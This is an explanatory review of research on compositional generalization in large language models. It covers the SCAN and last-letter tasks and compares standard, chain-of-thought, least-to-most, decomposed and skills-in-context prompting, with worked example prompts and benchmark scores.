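# Compositional generalization through in-context prompting: showing skills and their composition together, and grounding each reasoning step

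## What is compositional generalization, and how does a prompt test it?

Compositional generalization is the ability to solve a new problem by combining parts one already knows. People rely on it whenever they use language. For example, someone who learns a new verb can immediately follow an instruction to do that action twice. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s over whether neural networks can do the same. The debate has since moved to large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. Researchers usually test these models for compositional generalization through the prompt, the text a user gives the model.

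In one simple test, a prompt demonstrates that "apple, banana" gives "ea", the last letters of the two words joined together, and then asks for the same with twelve other words. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a milder version with names, in which "Amy Brown" gives "yn". After examples of two-word names, the model had to handle names of three and four words. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested lists of up to twelve words. *Skills-in-Context* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested lists of up to a hundred words, with examples of only one or two.

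Solving the twelve-word problem takes a few skills, or basic operations: splitting the list into words, finding the last letter of a word, and adding a letter to the string so far. Chen and colleagues also count as a skill an operation that is itself built from other skills. Composition is the way the skills fit together, which here means going through the list and adding each word's last letter to the string. A model can have every skill and still get the answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues examined the errors their best prompt still produced and found very few wrong last letters. Most of the errors came from joining the letters, such as adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte" again.

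In-context learning means that the model picks up the task from the text of the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This makes the test easy to run, since two examples can stand in for a training set. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual procedure for models that are too large to retrain easily. For each test problem, the prompt includes a few solved examples, chosen so that together they contain every part of the problem.

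### Standard and chain-of-thought prompting

In standard prompting, the model gives its answer directly, without writing out intermediate steps. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. A few-shot prompt, a form that became popular with the language model GPT-3 in 2020, puts some question-and-answer pairs first. For the last-letter task, Zhou and colleagues used two pairs, in which "think, machine" outputs "ke" and "think, machine, learning" outputs "keg". The model has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new list.

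Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced, puts the intermediate steps into each example. The answer to "think, machine" first gives the last letter of each word, "k" and "e", and then joins them. The model continues the pattern, so it writes out similar steps for the new problem before it answers.

Wei and colleagues tested why writing out reasoning steps helps by trying variants on grade-school word problems. In one, the model replaced the reasoning with a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. In another, it gave the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as standard prompting, which suggests that the benefit depends on steps in words that the answer can build on, and that extra room to compute or a reminder of relevant knowledge is not enough. Among the models of 2022, only those with around a hundred billion parameters benefited. Smaller ones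 wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

Chain-of-thought prompting worked almost perfectly on the last-letter task with the largest models when the test lists were as long as those in the examples, but accuracy fell as the lists grew.

### New combinations and longer problems

Researchers use "compositional generalization" for two different abilities, which Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues separated in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) using terms from philosophy and linguistics. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training. Hupkes and colleagues test systematicity by presenting two words together that the network has only seen separately, and they test productivity by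 training on short sequences and testing on long ones. Many researchers now call productivity length generalization (*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, 2025). The prompting literature commonly calls it easy-to-hard generalization, a term that also covers problems that need more steps than the examples did.

A formula that Xu and colleagues take over from earlier work makes the difference plain. A compositional task has the form

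f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K)),

where the input x consists of K components c₁ to c_K, each φ turns one component into a piece of the output, and g puts the pieces together. A test of new combinations keeps K fixed. Every value of every component turns up somewhere in the examples, and the test pairs them in ways the examples did not. With "brown cat", K is two. In the last-letter task each φ takes the last letter of a word and g joins the letters, but between example and test K itself goes from two to twelve. The parts and the rule for combining them stay as they were, and the rule has to run for longer.

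The experiment that prompted most of the modern work already included both kinds of test. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language whose commands a network has to translate into sequences of actions. The commands combine four verbs ("walk", "run", "look", "jump") and "turn" with directions, repetitions and the connectives "and" and "after". For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. Each command has exactly one correct translation, so a learner that found the rules could translate all of them.

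Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read and write one word at a time and dominated machine translation at the time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best network got 99.8% right. With only 4% of the commands in training, it still got about 93%. In the length test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands between 24 and 48, and the best network got 20.8% right. This was partly because networks stopped too early, but even when Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length, the best result was 60.2%.

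The other test measured whether the network could use a known command in new combinations. The network learned "jump" only on its own, but learned "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. When Lake and Baroni instead isolated "turn left", the best network got 90.3% right. This is probably because turning left is part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen that action combined with others, which it had not for "jump". Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining ones to only 38.3%, and it took 32 to reach 88.4%. People seem to need no such examples, although Lake and Baroni did not test human subjects on SCAN.

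Researchers disputed from the start how much this proved about neural networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied directly, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022), Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues got near-perfect results on the single-word test from standard networks by making simple changes to the training data, so the earlier failure depended a good deal on that data. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues used prompting to solve the length test almost completely, with 14 worked examples and a method that splits each command into shorter ones. SCAN is still in use, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) counts it among four standard benchmarks.

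Prompting studies mostly used the length test. The last-letter experiments of Wei, Zhou and Chen and their colleagues all vary the number of words, and Chen and colleagues state that their main concern is easy-to-hard generalization. Their other tasks also mostly test length, with sums that have more digits or number sequences that have more entries, though the question-answering benchmark CommaQA-E does include questions with unseen compositions. They use "systematic generalization" for the setting in which the prompt contains every skill the problem needs, whereas elsewhere the phrase means compositional generalization that holds reliably across new combinations. Passing their last-letter test shows that a model can keep applying a known procedure to longer inputs, but not whether it can arrange the same skills in a different order.

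Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested compositional generalization in *From Copying to Composition* with prompts that define four word endings, such as "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to produce the fourth, for example "wug-or-nak" for many big wugs. A model that copies the most similar example will prefer "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the correct one, and three were in between. Model size did not determine the result, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model composed. They also followed one model, OLMo-2-7B, through its training. It could recover each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of words and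 word fragments before it could rank the missing combination first.

### What "unseen" is measured against

"Out of distribution" usually means unlike a model's training data, but in a prompting study it means unlike the examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues count a test as out-of-domain when it needs more steps than the examples. Chen and colleagues treat lists of one or two words as in distribution and lists of four or more as out of distribution. By the same convention, if the examples add two-digit numbers, five-digit addition counts as unseen, even though any large language model has been trained on many five-digit sums.

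The two meanings coincide for a network that learns only from the experimenter's own data, as in SCAN. A language model, however, has already been trained on a large part of the internet, so its training data may have included the supposedly new combinations. Xu and colleagues call this problem combination leakage. Outsiders usually can't check for it because, according to *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark for question answering, developers often keep the training data private, and published training data is so large that one can search it for little more than exact strings.

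Invented symbols reduce the worry about leakage from training data. Yang and colleagues drew new words, endings and pairings for every prompt, so no model could have memorised that "many" goes with "-nak". In experiments for *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023), pretrained models lost much of their accuracy when unfamiliar words replaced the familiar ones in a compositional test, while models without pretraining did not. The loss suggests that leakage had inflated the pretrained models' scores, but some of it may come from the strangeness of the new words, so invented symbols can also make a model look worse than it is.

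The other remedy is to test on larger problems. Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to know what their models saw in training, but they expect any last-letter problems on the web to be short, perhaps four or five words rather than twelve. As support, they cite low scores without examples, below 50% in most of their harder cases. Scores were that low for multiplication, but in their own results ChatGPT got 77% of the twelve-word last-letter lists right without examples and fell below half only at fifty words. This result does not show that ChatGPT had seen such lists before, since it may simply be able to do the task, but it does mean that twelve words were too few to make the problem new for it. Whatever the list length, a model may also have learned the procedure itself in training, in which case the examples in the prompt may only indicate which procedure to use.

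Even when the training data are fully known, it can be hard to tell whether a test composition is new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that a composition isn't new just because its sequence of operations never occurred in training, since two sequences can compute the same function. For example, if a string's most frequent letter is a vowel, keeping only the vowels and then picking the most frequent letter gives the same result as doing the steps in reverse order. A model that has learned one order can answer the other without composing anything. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and they found that it accounted for most of the apparent success of models that learn from final answers alone. Accuracy on unseen sequences rose from near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training to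 roughly 80% when all of them did. They would therefore call a composition unseen only if no training composition computes the same function.

Their second factor is module coverage, which is whether each operation occurs in training in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as in the test. Models that learned from written-out steps coped well with new sequences of the same length, but did well on other lengths only when these were close to the training length. This matters for the last-letter task because two-word examples demonstrate only the first two steps, while a twelve-word list needs ten more, in positions the examples never reach. Pruthi and colleagues trained their networks, most of them small, on the task they tested, so the result applies to a large model with a prompt only by analogy.

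## What does a prompt that shows skills and their composition look like?

Chen and colleagues call their prompt structure skills-in-context prompting, or SKiC. The prompt has three parts. The first lists skills, each with a simple example that uses only that skill. The second gives composite examples, usually two, that solve whole problems by combining skills. The third is the new problem. In the composite examples, each step that applies a skill also includes the skill's name, which Chen and colleagues call grounding the step.

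The following prompt has this structure. Like theirs for the last-letter task, it lists two skills, and its composite examples have only two words.

```
SKILLS
Skill SPLIT: number the words in a list.
   Example: "stone, bird" becomes 1 stone, 2 bird.
Skill LAST: find the last letter of one word.
   Example: "stone" ends in e.

HOW TO COMBINE THE SKILLS
Problem: join the last letters of "garden, music".
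1. Using SPLIT, the words are 1 garden, 2 music.
2. Go through the words and collect the letters.
   a. Using LAST, word 1, garden, ends in n. Letters so far: n
   b. Using LAST, word 2, music, ends in c. Letters so far: n, c
3. The letters are n, c. The answer is nc.

Problem: join the last letters of "paper, salt".
1. Using SPLIT, the words are 1 paper, 2 salt.
2. Go through the words and collect the letters.
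   a. Using LAST, word 1, paper, ends in r. Letters so far: r
   b. Using LAST, word 2, salt, ends in t. Letters so far: r, t
3. The letters are r, t. The answer is rt.

NEW PROBLEM
Join the last letters of "window, planet, chair".
```

A model that follows the pattern continues like this:

```
1. Using SPLIT, the words are 1 window, 2 planet, 3 chair.
2. Go through the words and collect the letters.
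   a. Using LAST, word 1, window, ends in w. Letters so far: w
   b. Using LAST, word 2, planet, ends in t. Letters so far: w, t
   c. Using LAST, word 3, chair, ends in r. Letters so far: w, t, r
3. The letters are w, t, r. The answer is wtr.
```

Line 2c has no counterpart in the prompt, because neither composite example has a third word. The model has to infer that step 2 continues for as many words as step 1 found.

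Neither skill covers joining the letters, the step where Zhou and colleagues found most of the errors. The running list handles this step. Each line copies the letters so far and adds one, keeping them separate until the answer. Chen and colleagues include an output in which ChatGPT does this for ten words. The copying lengthens the output, since ten words require writing 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 letters and a hundred words would require 5,050.

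Besides including skills, the format differs from an ordinary worked example by numbering the words and keeping a running list. Either feature might help a model keep track of its position. If the chain-of-thought examples in a comparison lack these features, a better score for SKiC does not show that the skills caused the improvement.

### The same problem in other prompts

The table shows how four other kinds of prompt handle the same three words.

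| Prompt | What its examples contain | What the model writes for "window, planet, chair" | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Lists with their answers, such as "garden, music" and "nc" | wtr | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | The last letter of each word, then the answer | "window" ends in w, "planet" in t and "chair" in r, which makes wtr | 1 |
| Least-to-most | How to cut a list into shorter lists, and how to extend a solved list by one word | "window, planet" and "window, planet, chair"; then wt; then wt and r make wtr | 3 |
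| Decomposed | A plan that names helper prompts, and separate examples for each helper | Split: window, planet, chair. Last letters: w, t, r. Merge: wtr | 21 |

Zhou and colleagues' least-to-most prompting has two stages. The model first splits the problem into easier subproblems, following examples of such splits. For a list of words, the subproblems are shorter lists that grow by one word at a time. The model then solves the subproblems in order, and the prompt for each one includes the answers to the earlier ones.

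The examples for the solving stage come in linked pairs. One example solves a two-word list from scratch, and the other adds a word to the same list and builds on the first answer, so "garden, music, paper" begins with "nc" and adds "r". When the prompt had a single pair, 7 of 20 sampled failures on four-word lists came from the model choosing the wrong kind of step. For "upper, unexpectedly", instead of starting from scratch, it took "er" as the answer for "upper" and added "y", which gave "ery" instead of "ry". These errors disappeared when Zhou and colleagues added a second pair.

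The running list in a SKiC prompt builds the answer in much the same way, one letter at a time, but within a single output.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each skill its own prompt. A prompt called the decomposer contains example plans, in which each line is a question labeled with the name of the handler that should answer it. A handler is usually another prompt with its own examples. An ordinary program reads the label, sends the question to that handler and adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt, so that the model can write the next question.

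For the three-word list, the plan uses one handler to split the list, another to find the last letter of each word and a third to merge the letters. The GPT-3 model that Khot and colleagues used was poor at picking out a letter by its position, so they gave the letter-finding handler its own plan. For "chair", it writes (c, 1), (h, 2), (a, 3), (i, 4), (r, 5) and then selects the letter from that list. With their published prompts, three words take 21 model calls: four for the main plan, one to split, one to merge and five for each word.

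The labels in these plans look like the skill names in a SKiC prompt, but a label determines which prompt receives the question. SKiC uses a single prompt, and the model continues writing after it names a skill, so the name can help only by influencing the words that follow it.

Separate handlers have some advantages over a single prompt. A handler for a hard skill can contain many examples of just that skill, and a developer can test it separately or replace it with a calculator or a search engine. A plan can also call itself on a smaller problem. For example, to reverse a long list, Khot and colleagues' prompt keeps halving it until the pieces are short enough for chain-of-thought prompting to reverse reliably.

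### Problems that do not form a chain

Chen and colleagues argue that two-stage methods suit only problems that break down into a simple sequence, unlike multiplication and dynamic programming. The difference is easier to see in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which draws calculations as graphs. Each point is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values it needs. Joining the last letters of words gives almost a chain, since each new string needs only the previous string and one more word.

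The steps of long multiplication form a branching graph. Multiplying 23 by 47 takes four products: 20 × 40 = 800, 20 × 7 = 140, 3 × 40 = 120 and 3 × 7 = 21. Each digit is used in two of them, no product depends on another, and the total, 1,081, depends on all four. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen products. Dziri and colleagues measure this branching by dividing the number of values in the graph by the length of its longest path. The models they tested with no examples in the prompt did worse as this ratio rose.

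Dynamic programming means solving a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it. The task that Chen and colleagues take over from Dziri and colleagues asks for the highest sum one can get from a row of numbers without taking two neighbours. Their composite examples work from the right-hand end. If Aᵢ is the number in position i and Dᵢ is the best sum from that position onwards, then

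Dᵢ = max(Dᵢ₊₁, Aᵢ + Dᵢ₊₂, 0).

The three options are to skip the number, to take it and skip its neighbour, or to take nothing. For the row 4, 1, 2, 6, this gives D₄ = 6, D₃ = 6, D₂ = max(6, 1 + 6, 0) = 7 and D₁ = max(7, 4 + 6, 0) = 10, which comes from taking the 4 and the 6. Each value depends on the two calculated before it, so a method that passed only the latest answer to the next step would fail.

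This makes the prompts harder to write, but it does not rule out the two-stage methods. The values in such a graph can always be ordered so that each comes after the values it needs, and Dziri and colleagues used such an order to write out the steps for their models. Least-to-most prompting keeps all the earlier answers in the prompt, so the two that dynamic programming needs would be there. Khot and colleagues designed decomposed prompting to allow recursion and other plans that are not simple sequences. Chen and colleagues did not run least-to-most prompting on multiplication or addition because they found it difficult to design a linear split, and their dynamic programming results do not include it either. Their case that SKiC is more general therefore depends on how easy the prompts are to write.

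### Where the skill list comes from

For a narrow task, a person can write the skill list by hand. Chen and colleagues looked at fewer than ten sample problems, noted the operations they shared, and added one or two simple examples of each. They then wrote the composite examples. They judge the effort similar to that of writing chain-of-thought examples, and SKiC usually needs fewer examples.

This is plausible for last letters, where the list of skills has two short entries, but other tasks take more work. The addition prompt contains all hundred sums of two single digits, and tables for subtracting 10 and for comparing numbers with 10. One composite example adds 86 and 964 in six steps, lining up the digits, adding each pair and then working through the carries one by one. The prompt's writer has to choose a procedure and spell out steps that most people would do in their heads.

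For a broad field, the model can draft the list of skills and a person can review it. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Chen and colleagues asked the model for the basic skills in each subject, such as algebra or geometry, and then for a description of each skill. They also gave ChatGPT solved problems and asked which skills these required. From last-letter problems it extracted four skills: identifying the words, finding their last letters, joining the letters and forming a new sequence. These worked as well as the hand-written skills on problems with twelve words.

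Even when the model lists the skills, a person still writes the composite examples that show how they fit together. For MATH, there were seven, one for each subject. Some steps in these examples name skills that are not on the list, such as Pascal's triangle. Chen and colleagues did this on purpose, to encourage the model to use its internal skills, which it learned in training.

The printed prompts contain some mistakes. The MATH list describes the skill "Complex Number" with a sentence about the quadratic formula. The prompt for SCAN, the language of commands such as "jump twice", describes the skill of decomposing commands as finding the largest number in a list. The examples beside that description are correct, and ChatGPT solved all the SCAN commands in the test. If Chen and colleagues ran the prompt as printed, the model cannot have relied much on the description.

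### One stage or several

Chen and colleagues prefer a single stage because an early mistake in a multi-stage method can ruin every later stage. A single stage also needs only one model call and can replace chain-of-thought prompting wherever people already use it. A single-stage prompt can still split a problem into parts. In their prompt for CommaQA-E, a question-answering benchmark, the two skills are decomposing a question and answering a simple one. To find the films in which people from a certain country acted, the model first writes two smaller questions, who comes from that country and which films they acted in, and then answers both in the same output.

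When a task is split across several prompts, a mistake in one step can make the later steps fail. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) compared giving models all the instructions for a data analysis at once with giving them a separate prompt for each step. Gemini Flash 3 produced all the expected files in every run when it had the instructions together. With separate prompts, it never produced them all, because it mishandled file paths at the second step and the later steps could not run.

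However, an early mistake can still make the answer wrong when the model writes all the steps in one output. If line 2b of the worked example gave the wrong letter for "planet", that letter would stay in the running list and end up in the answer. Dziri and colleagues argue that such errors compound as the number of steps grows, even in a single output.

The clearer advantage of one call is that the model can always see the whole problem. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the same multi-stage pipelines with and without showing the original problem to the later stages. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, solved 15.0% of a sample of MATH problems when each of four stages received only the previous stage's output, 55.5% when every stage also saw the problem, and 79.5% in a single call. The loss was largest when a stage had to reduce the problem to a list of quantities,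 which tends to drop the relationships between them.

Bu and colleagues note that, of the two older methods, least-to-most prompting carries every earlier answer forward, whereas decomposed prompting gives each handler only its own question. The question is enough in the last-letter task, where a handler might have to find the last letter of "planet". The missing context matters more in word problems, where the meaning of a number depends on the rest of the text.

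Splitting a task into separate calls can also work better than using one. Khot and colleagues wrote out their whole letter-joining procedure as a single chain-of-thought prompt, and it did worse than the separate handlers. A similar prompt for reversing lists failed with a weaker model, and they attribute this to the prompt's length and complexity. Neither prompt listed skills or named them in its steps, so neither tested SKiC.

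*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) comes closer. Models had to decide whether to answer a question or refuse, given the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. When the risk was high, a single prompt that outlined the three skills needed seldom beat a simpler prompt that only stated the risk. Splitting the skills across a chain of prompts gave consistently better results, and the models far more often calculated the expected value of answering. When the risk was low, both methods did worse on average than not mentioning the risk. The single prompt named the skills but, unlike a SKiC prompt, mainly gave instructions, so this is only indirect evidence against using a single stage.

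Another drawback of SKiC is that broader domains need longer skill lists. Chen and colleagues list two skills for the last-letter task, fifteen for grade-school word problems and nearly thirty for MATH. They concede that writing such lists may not be feasible for tasks that need a vast range of skills.

Long lists can also make it harder for a model to choose the right skill. The evidence comes from newer AI agents, whose "skills" are packages of instructions that the model can load when needed. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) measures how often a model picks the best skill for a task from short descriptions of all of them. Accuracy was 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256, according to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026). In *Skill-Use* (2026), performance dropped mainly between one skill and ten,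 usually because the model used no skill at all rather than the wrong one.

SKiC prompts give more guidance than these libraries, because the composite examples show when to use a skill. But a few examples cannot cover every skill in a long list. The list for word problems includes a skill for adding several numbers that none of the composite examples uses, so the model has to work out when to apply it. It did so correctly in a solution that Chen and colleagues print to a problem about four people picking strawberries.

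## How does it compare with standard and chain-of-thought prompting?

Chen and colleagues compared SKiC with other prompts on tasks that need only a short list of skills. SKiC scored highest in nearly every comparison, and its lead usually grew with the size of the problem. For example, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from late 2022, joined the last letters of two words correctly at least 97% of the time whenever the prompt contained examples. With twelve words, it was correct 10% of the time with standard prompting, 31% with chain-of-thought prompting and 98% with SKiC.

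It is harder to tell how much of this lead comes from the skills, since the prompts also differ in other ways. The models all date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have since replaced them, so the scores are useful for comparing prompts but not for judging what models can do now.

### Length tests before SKiC

The first test of this kind, by Wei and colleagues, went only from two-word to four-word names. PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, got 7.6% of two-word names right with standard prompting and almost all of them with chain-of-thought prompting. Standard prompting failed on longer names, while chain-of-thought prompting got 94.8% right at three words but only 63.0% at four. With chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters dropped faster, from about 85% at two words to 59.6% at three and 13.4% at four.

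Zhou and colleagues tested lists of up to twelve words, with 500 random lists for each length. They mainly used code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model for writing code. On twelve-word lists, the model got none right with standard prompting, 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 74.0% with least-to-most prompting.

They also tried to improve chain-of-thought prompting by using eight examples with unrelated lists. These show the model more variety than least-to-most examples, which have to build on each other. The score on twelve-word lists rose to 38.4%, but the prompt was 573 tokens (words or word fragments) long. The least-to-most prompt scored 74.0% with 123 tokens.

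The gap was far wider on SCAN. On the length test, which Lake and Baroni's networks mostly failed, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% with least-to-most prompting, 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 16.7% with standard prompting. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 examples of turning commands into actions, but it lacked the eight examples of splitting a long command into short ones, and the model did not solve the command in stages. Those two differences account for the gap. Least-to-most prompting did equally well on SCAN's other tests. In six of its 13 failures on the length test, the model misinterpreted "twice" or "thrice" after "around". In the other seven, it treated "after" as if it were "and", which puts the actions in the wrong order.

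The length test was somewhat easier for the model than for Lake and Baroni's networks, which had to write out every action. The model wrote its answers in Python shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2 for "look twice", and a script expanded them, so a command that needs 48 actions took only a short expression. The shorthand alone can't explain the result, because the chain-of-thought prompt used it too. Zhou and colleagues also found that, after a few examples, the model could expand the expressions itself with 99.7% accuracy.

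Older or differently trained GPT-3 models did worse with the same prompts. Least-to-most prompting got 76.0% with text-davinci-002 on a sample of 100 commands and 60.7% with code-davinci-001. Chain-of-thought prompting got none right with either.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the success on both tasks to how easily lists and SCAN commands can be split. Grade-school word problems are not easy to split, and on those least-to-most prompting beat chain-of-thought prompting by less than two points overall, though by six on problems that needed five steps or more. Even on last letters, it got a quarter of the twelve-word lists wrong and needed a separate model call for each added word. SKiC was meant to eliminate those errors with a single call.

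### What Chen and colleagues tested

The first version of the SKiC experiments, from 2023, used text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta. The dynamic programming test also used GPT-4. The final version, which Chen and colleagues published in the proceedings of a language-processing conference in November 2024, added longer lists, SCAN and the newer LLaMA2 models.

Every test used problems larger than the examples, except CommaQA-E and SCAN, where the questions or commands combine parts in different ways. Standard, chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts each contained four examples, decomposed prompts contained twelve, and SKiC prompts contained two composite examples. These counts understate how many examples SKiC uses, because they leave out the simple ones in the skill list. The multiplication prompt, for instance, also contains ninety products of single digits.

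The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the hardest cases. The multi-stage method is least-to-most prompting for last letters and decomposed prompting for CommaQA-E. A dash means Chen and colleagues reported no score.

| Task (size in the examples, then in the test) | Model | Standard | Chain-of-thought | Multi-stage | SKiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters (1–2 words, then 12) | text-davinci-003 | 10 | 31 | 80 | 98 |
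| Last letters (1–2 words, then 100) | ChatGPT | 28 | 56 | 76 | 100 |
| Addition (2–3 digits, then 7) | text-davinci-003 | 58.5 | 38 | – | 98.5 |
| Multiplication (2–3 digits, then 5) | ChatGPT | 0 | 2 | – | 48.5 |
| Dynamic programming (4–5 numbers, then 8) | ChatGPT | 0 | 55.5 | – | 92 |
| CommaQA-E (new kinds of question) | ChatGPT | 40.3 | 46.4 | 73.5 | 80.8 |
| SCAN | ChatGPT | – | 72.5 | – | 100 |

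### Last letters

With ChatGPT, the prompts differed much only on long lists. At twelve words, it scored 85% with chain-of-thought prompting, 88% with least-to-most prompting and 100% with SKiC. The last-letter scores are all whole percentages, which would fit about a hundred test lists for each length. With so few lists, the three-point difference between chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting could easily be chance. At a hundred words, ChatGPT scored 56% with chain-of-thought prompting, 76% with least-to-most prompting and 100% with SKiC, and those differences are too large to easily be chance.

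Another table gives ChatGPT's chain-of-thought score for twelve words as 72.5% instead of 85%. The 72.5% looks like a mistake. In a test of different example words, the chain-of-thought score is 91.4%, which is exactly the average of ChatGPT's main scores from four to twelve words if the twelve-word score is 85%. The neighbouring table gives 72.5% as the chain-of-thought score on SCAN, so someone may have copied it from there. SKiC scored 100% in both tables, so it leads by 15 points if chain-of-thought scored 85% and by 27.5 points if it scored 72.5%.

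A formatting detail may also have helped SKiC. In the output that Chen and colleagues print for ten words, ChatGPT leaves spaces between the letters of its answer ("n e s y d n e e r t"), so it never joins them into one string, the step where least-to-most prompting made most of its errors. Language models process text as tokens, and a run of letters without spaces splits into irregular tokens, which makes it easy to drop or repeat a letter. If the other prompts asked for a joined string, as those of Zhou and colleagues did, SKiC had an easier last step.

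### Addition and multiplication

Chain-of-thought prompting made text-davinci-003 worse at addition. With it, the model got 68.5% at five digits and 42% at six, compared with 92% and 80.5% with standard prompting, which uses plain question-and-answer pairs. SKiC's 60-point lead over chain-of-thought prompting at seven digits is therefore due as much to a poor baseline as to SKiC, and its 40-point lead over standard prompting is the fairer measure. ChatGPT was already good at addition. At seven digits it got 83.5% with standard prompting, 80% with chain-of-thought prompting and 100% with SKiC.

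Algorithmic prompting, a 2022 method whose examples spell out an arithmetic procedure in full detail, is a closer competitor to SKiC. With two such examples, ChatGPT reached 90% on seven-digit addition, halfway between its scores with chain-of-thought prompting and with SKiC. So any prompt that showed the carrying clearly could have produced part of SKiC's gain over chain-of-thought prompting.

The detailed procedure helped much less on multiplication. Algorithmic prompting got 20% at four digits and 0% at five, while SKiC got 72% and 48.5%. The SKiC prompt has the model write out every product in the long multiplication and add them one at a time. In one printed output, ChatGPT correctly computes 1,467 × 7,651 this way, using 16 products and 15 additions. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 products and 24 additions, some of them on ten-digit numbers, and a single mistake makes the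 answer wrong.

Chen and colleagues traced 83% of a sample of multiplication errors to adding large numbers. The prompt includes a skill for adding several numbers, but that skill only splits the sum into pairs, and the model has to add each pair without writing out the steps. When they also included the digit-by-digit addition skill, ChatGPT got every two-digit and three-digit product right. Without it, ChatGPT had scored 82% on three-digit products.

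This fits their account well, since the model failed where the prompt lacked a skill and recovered when the prompt included it. But the examples use two- and three-digit numbers, and the more important failures were at four and five digits. They say that going further would have needed models with a longer context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. A prompt that spells out every addition of every product becomes very long, which remains a drawback of this kind of prompting after 2023.

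### Dynamic programming

One task was to find the highest sum of numbers in a list without taking any two neighbours. The examples had four or five numbers, and the tests had up to eight. Between four and eight numbers, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 55.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 98% to 92% with SKiC. At eight numbers, GPT-4 got 72% with chain-of-thought prompting and 98% with SKiC, while text-davinci-003 got 2% and 42.5% respectively.

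This is probably the best comparison with chain-of-thought prompting. Chen and colleagues built the chain-of-thought examples from the worked solutions that Dziri and colleagues had used for the same task. Those solutions already write out the intermediate values, so the baseline didn't skip the hard part. On this task, Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the SKiC prompt, and accuracy fell when either the skill list or the naming of skills in each step was missing.

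The standard baseline is less convincing. The numbers run from −5 to 5, so the right answer for a row of eight numbers always lies between 0 and 20, and a model that guessed sensible sums would sometimes be right. But ChatGPT scored 0% both with four examples and with none. Something besides the lack of reasoning steps probably hurt its performance, perhaps the required answer format.

### New combinations

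CommaQA-E and SCAN come closest to testing new combinations of known parts. CommaQA-E questions are about invented people, films and awards, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right.

On questions with unseen compositions, SKiC beat decomposed prompting by seven or eight points with text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, and by more than eleven with LLaMA-65B. These leads are smaller than on the length tests, but decomposed prompting was also a stronger baseline than chain-of-thought prompting, outscoring it by 27 points with ChatGPT.

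With SKiC, ChatGPT answered 80.8% of the unseen compositions correctly and 70.0% of the ordinary test questions, and decomposed prompting also did better on the unseen compositions. This is likely because those compositions are unseen only relative to the benchmark's training set, which is not used to train a prompted model. A prompt with two examples leaves out most kinds of question in both parts of the test. The higher scores therefore show that SKiC works on this benchmark, but the split does not isolate the ability to recombine skills as the SCAN test with "jump" did.

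Chen and colleagues show one case where decomposed prompting failed and SKiC succeeded. The question was which films had actors from a country called Whime. The handler that looked up the people found Midcareer, "from the country of Whime", but missed Muntaril, who "grew up in the nation of Whime". The later steps never looked for Muntaril's films, so the answer contained only two of the four. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the separate stages, but SKiC succeeded because it did not miss Muntaril.

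SKiC can also produce a right answer despite a mistake along the way. In another printed output, ChatGPT has to list the films written by either of two people, and it misses one of Haldron's. The final list is still correct because the other person also wrote that film.

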